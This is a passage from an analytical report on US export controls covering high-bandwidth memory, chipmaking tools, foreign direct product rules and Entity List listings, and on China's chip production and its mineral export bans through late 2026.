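Chinese companies had ample time to stockpile HBM before the controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks from Samsung before the ban. Huawei's Ascend 910C, then its leading AI chip, uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. That is an outside estimate, but even half as many stacks would have kept production going well after the compliance date.

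The stockpile is the best evidence that the rule came too late. BIS knew HBM was important in October 2023, when it told chip factories to treat an order as suspicious if the product combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors, but it did not control the memory itself for another 14 months.

HBM also continued to enter China inside finished processors, first NVIDIA's H20 and later a small number of H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists AMD's MI325X as another chip eligible for the same case-by-case review as the H200. Such processors give Chinese developers more computing power, but they do not help Huawei make Ascend chips unless someone removes the memory. SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that a supply chain existed for this purpose, with HBM2E attached so weakly to a simple logic chip that buyers could easily detach it. If so, the exporters were exploiting the controls'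 distinction between memory and packaged processors.

### Chinese production in late 2026

CXMT has begun making HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, but not yet enough to replace imports. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was producing it in small amounts. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, meaning early output from a process that is not fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027. Reuters reported in late October, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of the two people expected limited production to begin within two months.

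Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E meets its specifications, according to the same people, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. CXMT must therefore make two to three and a half times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung was already selling HBM4. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, connects CXMT's decision to start production anyway with China's memory shortage and the restrictions on importing equipment.

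### Is HBM the binding limit?

The best evidence that memory is the main constraint on Chinese AI chip output is how much chipmakers will pay for it. Reuters' sources said that these companies could not get enough advanced memory to increase output, and were looking for it through unofficial channels at up to several times the normal price. They would be unlikely to do that if they were short mainly of processor dies. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have also raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose, but this is weaker evidence because memory has become more expensive worldwide.

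Estimates of Huawei's output support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT might make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. At that rate, a year of domestic supply would be enough for less than a fifth as many chips as the stockpile. The forecast now looks optimistic, at least for HBM3E, because CXMT has low yields and started late.

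Critics of the rule argue that it sped up the creation of a Chinese supplier. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters' sources, so the project may have started before the December rule, though not before people expected one. China had also wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades. But the rule did give CXMT captive customers, whose orders will pay for the company to improve. Few chip designers would choose slower, more expensive memory from an unproven production line if they could order from SK Hynix.

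The controls appear to have limited Chinese AI chip production by late 2026, though the stockpile delayed their effect. How long the limit lasts depends largely on how quickly CXMT can raise its yields with the equipment it has or can still buy.

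## Chipmaking equipment, foreign-made tools and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) came out on the same day in October as the new chip thresholds. It covered the machines a Chinese company would need to make restricted chips itself. Five companies dominate the market for these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

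### The October 2023 equipment rule

BIS abolished ECCN 3B090, the code it had created for chipmaking tools a year earlier, and moved most of its contents into ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002. It expected other governments to adopt the same controls and thought companies would find them easier to follow under codes that already existed. It also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every country in Group D:5.

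The rule added controls on machines that grow thin crystal layers of silicon and germanium, etch sideways beneath a transistor, deposit very thin metal films, and heat or clean wafers. BIS said manufacturers used the newly controlled machines almost exclusively for advanced logic chips. It dropped one existing control, on a machine that deposits cobalt, after a company pointed out that plants had used such machines to make much older chips for over a decade.

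The rule also covered more lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto a wafer. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Immersion machines, the previous generation, shine 193-nanometre light through a film of water. They cannot print the finest patterns of an advanced chip in a single exposure, so manufacturers split each pattern into several exposures, which must line up almost perfectly. BIS therefore based its test on the alignment error, called overlay. The rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and older ones with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, such as ASML's NXT:1980i.

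In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the chip on a 7-nanometre-class process using immersion machines rather than EUV. Taiwan's TSMC had introduced that generation of process in 2018.

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so BIS needed a legal basis for controlling them. US export control law normally doesn't apply to a foreign-made product bound for China if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value, an allowance called de minimis. For the older immersion machines, BIS cut the allowance to zero if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country had put them on its own control list. ASML could still sell them to Chinese plants that made only older chips. The Netherlands began requiring its own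 licences for these machines in September 2024.

### The tools added in December 2024

By the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) count, the December 2024 package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. Some of the machines help make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which start as deep, narrow holes in the silicon. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) covers etching machines designed to make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. At 7 micrometres per minute, a hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes to etch.

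The manufacturer fills the holes with metal and thins the wafer by grinding its back. Another newly controlled machine then etches away the remaining silicon until the ends of the metal show. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven, so the machine must compensate for differences in thickness.

BIS also added nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into a coating on the wafer like a stamp. Since it does not project the pattern with light, it could be a way around the ban on EUV. The software controls include computational lithography programs, which calculate how to distort a pattern in advance so that it prints correctly. The programs help a plant print finer features with immersion machines.

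In the same rule, BIS clarified that a software key needs the same licence as the program it unlocks. If BIS added a company to the Entity List after the company bought a design program, the supplier needs a licence to renew the key.

BIS also sorted the equipment by how specialised it was. Tools it considered specific to advanced chips stayed in 3B001 and 3B002, and exporters need a licence to send them anywhere in China. Tools that also had legitimate uses in older plants went into two new codes, 3B993 and 3B994, which have no nationwide licence requirement. BIS moved several existing items down to 3B993, including the older immersion machines. The December package therefore loosened some equipment controls for ordinary Chinese plants while tightening them for the plants BIS named.

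### Two rules for foreign-made tools

BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools that relied on American technology. It wrote two new foreign direct product rules, which extend US law to such goods.

One rule covers specified tools in 3B001 and 3B002 if the exporter knows they are going to Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers most other chipmaking equipment, including everything in 3B993 and 3B994. It applies only if a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is a party to the transaction, or if the goods will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders.

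Under both rules, a foreign tool can fall under US law if it contains even one chip from a factory that used specified American equipment, or foreign equipment based on American technology. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and BIS concluded from supply-chain data that nearly all chip factories use such equipment. Exporters must therefore presume that any listed tool containing a chip is covered. They can rebut the presumption, but must investigate before shipping.

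The two new rules cover chips made abroad, so BIS changed the de minimis allowance to cover American chips in foreign-made tools. Under the usual 25 per cent allowance, a $10 million machine containing $50,000 worth of American chips would not be subject to US export controls. For the tools and buyers covered by the two rules, the allowance is zero, so a single American chip makes the machine subject to those controls.

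Together these provisions could have given Washington a veto over nearly every machine sold to China's advanced plants. BIS gave up much of that power by exempting 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, on the grounds that their governments can control the key tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33. A country outside the 33 can gain an exemption from the rule on specified tools by adopting equivalent controls.

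Suppose a Footnote 5 factory in China orders a Japanese inspection machine that finds defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, which puts it in 3B993. The manufacturer needs a US licence to ship the machine from a plant in Singapore, but not to ship it from Japan. The table also covers other exporters and a less sensitive tool, an ion implanter in 3B994, which fires atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties.

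| Exporter and place of shipment | Inspection machine (3B993) | Ion implanter (3B994) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| Japanese company, from Singapore | Licence | No US licence |
| Singaporean company, from Singapore | Licence | Licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | No US licence |
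| Chinese-owned company, from Japan | Licence | No US licence |

The Singaporean company could reasonably complain that a Japanese rival can take its customer. BIS partly anticipated this by reviewing licence applications case by case when another foreign tool does the same job and needs no licence, unless the buyer's listing sets a different policy.

### Who BIS listed

In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List, mainly the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries. BIS said the entities had developed large AI models and AI chips for defence purposes. It listed them under Footnote 4, which makes it hard for them to have chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

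The December 2024 listings targeted chip manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List and modified 14 existing Chinese entries. It applied Footnote 5 to nine of the new entities and seven of the existing ones, including SMIC, which had been on the list since 2020.

Many of the new entries are toolmakers, such as Naura, Piotech and the Huawei-linked SiCarrier. Others are chip plants, including SwaySure, which reportedly also has ties to Huawei. BIS also listed two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, for helping China acquire foreign chip technology.

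Two important companies were missing: the memory maker CXMT and the toolmaker AMEC. CXMT's absence matters more, because it is China's best hope of producing HBM. Exporters still need a licence to supply a plant that makes advanced DRAM, but they have to work out which of CXMT's plants qualify. Companies had complained about this problem after the 2022 rule and asked BIS to publish a list of advanced plants. BIS agreed that it was better to name plants where possible, but warned that its list would never be complete.

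### How companies get around a list of names

A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the subsidiary can order equipment until BIS notices and lists it too. In the December rule, BIS told exporters to be suspicious if a new customer shares managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or wants service for a machine designed for such a company.

BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company could order tools for a building that makes older chips and use them to make advanced chips next door. SemiAnalysis reported in October 2024 that SMIC had linked two such buildings with a bridge for carrying wafers. Under the December rule, if wafers can move between connected buildings and one of them makes advanced chips, exporters must treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise.

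BIS tried to solve the subsidiary problem in September 2025 with a rule that automatically covered any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities. The rule added listed owners' stakes together, so a joint venture in which two listed companies each held 25 per cent was covered. It applied for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year under a trade truce with China.

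The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the same truce. As of December 2026, SMIC's Entity List restrictions therefore still do not apply to its unlisted subsidiaries. Even if the rule returns, it will not cover firms that cooperate closely with a listed company but are not owned by one. Huawei is thought to work with several chip plants in this way.

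Chip designers can also use intermediaries to hide their identity. In 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor. The die matched one TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied supplying Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, which created a presumption against chips from unapproved designers. The November 2026 rule tightened that presumption. One way to overcome it is for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

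### What China bought and what it can make

China's equipment purchases rose after the controls began. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. In October 2025 a US House committee reported that the five leading toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China accounted for 39 per cent of their combined sales.

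Much of this equipment went to plants making older chips, which the United States had chosen not to restrict, so the totals do not prove that the controls failed. But many tools can make both older and advanced chips, and Chinese companies had good reason to buy early. The totals do show that China could still build a great deal of capacity under the controls.

SMIC's 2026 results reflect that growth. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter and that its revenue rose 36 per cent from a year earlier. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that third-quarter revenue reached $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China.

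SMIC's revenue is a poor guide to its advanced production because it earns most of its money from older chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that Chinese factories can now run at full capacity and profit from older chips but still lag in lithography, high-end measurement and leading-edge production.

Huawei's phone processors are better evidence. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of the Kirin 9030 found SMIC had packed transistors more densely but still had a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals. Lee describes the process as 7-nanometre-class, the same label analysts gave SMIC's work in 2023. TSMC had begun 2-nanometre production by the end of 2025.

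The two updates explain at most part of that gap. The Dutch government had blocked EUV sales since 2019, and a manufacturer without EUV would have struggled to get far beyond 7 nanometres anyway. The later controls more likely affected how many advanced chips SMIC can make and how many of them work. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call its limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Their comparison is only with design, however, and the shortage of HBM may restrict Huawei's output even more.

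China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT AI processor to be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. An early launch date gives little indication of how many of the processors SMIC will be able to make.

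### Delay, exemptions and lost sales

Critics who wanted tougher controls said BIS took too long. Reuters described a draft of the foreign-tool rule in July 2024, four months before its release, and Chinese companies were buying equipment at a record rate that year. The government's defence is that it was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, and that acting alone would have shifted orders from American toolmakers to their rivals. That is a good reason for the delay, but the delay still weakened the controls, because a chipmaking machine can run for well over a decade. Restrictions on spare parts and servicing only partly make up for this.

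The negotiations also led to the exemptions, which leave a gap wherever an ally's rules are narrower than America's. Japan and the Netherlands license exports of many advanced tools, but neither has copied the whole Footnote 5 system. A Japanese company can sell SMIC a 3B994 implanter from Japan without an American licence, while an American company needs one to ship a similar machine from the United States. BIS could have closed this gap by applying US law to allies' exports, but it would have risked losing their cooperation on lithography, where ASML has no real substitute.

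American toolmakers object that they bear the cost of the controls. In comments on the 2022 rule, companies warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape US jurisdiction. BIS replied that it had narrowed several controls and written more flexible licensing policies to reduce that incentive. The December 2024 rules made US jurisdiction harder to escape, since a foreign-made chip in a tool can now bring the tool under US law too. The rules also gave Chinese plants another reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers.

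So far the financial damage looks modest. Applied Materials' revenue from China fell from about $10.1 billion in its 2024 financial year to $8.5 billion in 2025, or from 37 per cent of its total revenue to 30 per cent. It had expected the December rules to cost it about $400 million in 2025, so most of the fall probably had other causes, such as Chinese plants buying less equipment after a spree. Its total revenue still rose, from $27.2 billion to $28.4 billion, because demand grew elsewhere. The AI boom makes lost Chinese sales easier to absorb, but the companies still have reason to worry about Chinese competitors in the longer term.

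### China's mineral export bans

China retaliated on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released the package. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials that have both civilian and military uses, and tightened its checks on graphite. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in specialised chips and infrared optics, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium, so American buyers had few alternatives.

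Some Chinese antimony probably still reached the United States through other countries despite the ban, much as restricted chips had reached China despite the American controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force. The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends 17 days before the Chinese suspension,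 so Beijing will know whether Washington has revived that rule before deciding what to do about the minerals.
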